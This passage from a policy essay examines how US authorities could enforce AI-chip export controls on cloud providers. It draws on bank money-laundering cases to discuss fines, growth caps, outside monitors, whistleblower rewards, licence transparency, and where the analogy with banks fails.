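The calculation also depends on what BIS counts as the sale. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 chips for $50,000 each and rents them out at $5 an hour for four years. The chips cost $50 million, and the rent comes to about $175 million. The maximum fine would be $100 million if BIS used the price of the chips and $350 million if it used the rent. With a 50% profit margin on the rent, a $100 million fine would deter only if the chance of punishment exceeded 88%. The new rule applies to movements of chips, so $100 million may be the legal maximum. Congress could settle this by basing the fine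 on rental income.

### Penalties and limits that would hurt

Penalties should at least exceed what the provider gained. UBS Financial Services delayed its promised fixes after its first fine, which suggests that it gained more from the delay than the fine cost it. Export law already addresses this better than the BSA because its maximum penalty rises with the size of the sale. BIS could also set a minimum penalty, such as all the provider's income from the illegal customer.

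The main objection is that heavy penalties would make providers refuse lawful customers. Small banks pulled back from drug-trafficking areas after enforcement became tougher in 2012, and a cloud company might likewise turn away any start-up with a Chinese founder. Reserving the heaviest penalties for providers that ignored warnings or hid customers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

A limit on growth, like TD Bank's asset cap, would be harder than a fine to treat as a business expense, because a cloud company that cannot install new chips quickly loses customers to faster rivals. The limit should apply to total processing performance (TPP) rather than the number of chips. A provider that replaced 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B300s would have the same number of chips but almost four times the TPP.

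BIS could impose a limit abroad by refusing export licences, but it would need a new law to impose one in the United States, where companies need no licence to buy chips. Cloud companies would object that a limit hurts customers who did nothing wrong, particularly when chips are scarce. Limiting only new capacity would do less harm, since existing customers would keep what they had.

A complete ban is more powerful but harder to sustain. In April 2018 BIS banned US exports to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for lying about how it had disciplined staff after an earlier violation. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July after the company paid $1 billion and agreed to replace its leaders.

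### Managers, monitors and deadlines

A named senior executive should be accountable for the checks, as in British banks. At MoneyGram, the sales department prevailed over Thomas Haider, the compliance chief. In a cloud company, the person who could overrule a compliance officer is probably the executive who approves large contracts, so that executive should be the one named. Companies could still name someone with little real power to take the blame. Requiring a signature on each contract above the threshold would at least record who made the decision.

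After a serious failure, an outside monitor should test the provider's controls. Applied Materials must audit itself, but internal audits proved unreliable at Danske Bank and HSBC. Standard Chartered's outside monitor found faults by rerunning the bank's payment searches. At a cloud company, the equivalent test would compare chip-hours with customer records and look for large users whose owners nobody had checked.

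Cloud companies could argue, as HSBC did, that publishing a monitor's report would help criminals. They could also argue that it might reveal a customer's research. A short public statement of the outcome would avoid both problems.

Deadlines should apply to the authorities as well as to providers, since supervisors waited years to act against HSBC. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, has also moved slowly. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, the investigation began in 2024, BIS agents interviewed the chief executive in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and Megaspeed may have done nothing illegal.

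A deadline need not require charges. Investigators can reasonably object that a deadline for charges would force them to bring weak cases or reveal their evidence too soon. If a serious problem remained after six months, which is a long time in AI training, BIS could, for example, be required to stop new chip deliveries or send Congress its written reasons for waiting.

### Informants and quiet waivers

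Employees can see things that a regulator with one officer in a region cannot. Someone in a data centre might notice that a customer from Singapore takes its instructions from Shanghai, much as Howard Wilkinson noticed suspicious customers at Danske. Egan and Heim recommended paying people who report such customers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects. Ten per cent of the Applied Materials fine would be $25 million.

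Many of the people with useful information work abroad, where American law can do little to stop an employer from dismissing them or a government from prosecuting them. Anonymous reporting and paying foreigners on the same terms as Americans would help. BIS would also need staff to read the reports, or it would repeat the mistake TD Bank made with warnings from its own branches.

Even a well-designed duty fails if officials stop enforcing it. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS told its staff to ignore it. Morrison Foerster says companies could not tell which parts of the older guidance still applied.

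Licences can also weaken a control without changing it. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to get approval for some chips bound for China through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By May, BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The public learned of the approvals in November, when a House committee released the records. The records list the chips as approved but not shipped, so they do not show that China received any.

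There may be good reasons to approve such exports, and a government needs to protect commercial secrets and keep room to bargain with China. BIS could still publish the number of chips approved and the general reason for approval every three months, without naming the buyers. An instruction not to enforce a rule could also expire after 90 days unless the agency formally began to repeal the rule. These safeguards would make it harder for a president to abandon the controls unnoticed, but they could not stop a president who was determined to do so, as the pardons in the cryptocurrency cases show.

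### Where the comparison with banks fails

The United States has thousands of banks but only a handful of companies that can supply compute on the largest scale. Having so few companies makes supervision cheaper, and Egan and Heim suggested that a small government team could make its own spot checks. It also gives each company more power over its regulator. Officials hesitated to prosecute HSBC because they feared damaging the financial system, and they would probably hesitate to restrict a cloud company that stores hospitals' records and runs government departments' software.

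AI computing customers can also be hard to refuse. A bank can usually close one account without much harm to itself or the country, but a single AI developer may provide a large share of a data centre's income and also supply models to the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A provider with one dominant customer would be tempted to overlook warning signs, as Riggs Bank did with Equatorial Guinea, and the regulator might be too. Some large technology companies also train models on their own chips, which leaves no outside customer to check.

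Foreign operators pose a different problem, because the United States cannot take back the chips they already have. The Treasury can hurt a foreign bank immediately by cutting off its dollar accounts, but BIS can only threaten to withhold future deliveries, software and repairs. That threat is serious for a company that plans to grow, but it does little to deter one set up to serve a single Chinese customer for a few years.

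Nvidia has more influence over such operators than most regulators do, much as correspondent banks had over Danske. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company now requires its partners to keep at least 51% of this business non-Chinese. A supplier can impose a rule like that much faster than a government can. But Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and its quota still allows Chinese customers up to 49% of the business. Downing puts the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips at $2.8 million, so anyone willing to break the rules has a lot to gain.

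The harm from a failed check may also be harder to undo than in banking. Launderers need banks repeatedly, so a bank that improves its controls can still stop the next payment. A developer needs the chips for only one training run to produce a dangerous model, and can then copy it to other computers. The authorities could still make TD Bank forfeit money years after the laundering, but a fine years after a training run would not remove the copies of the model.
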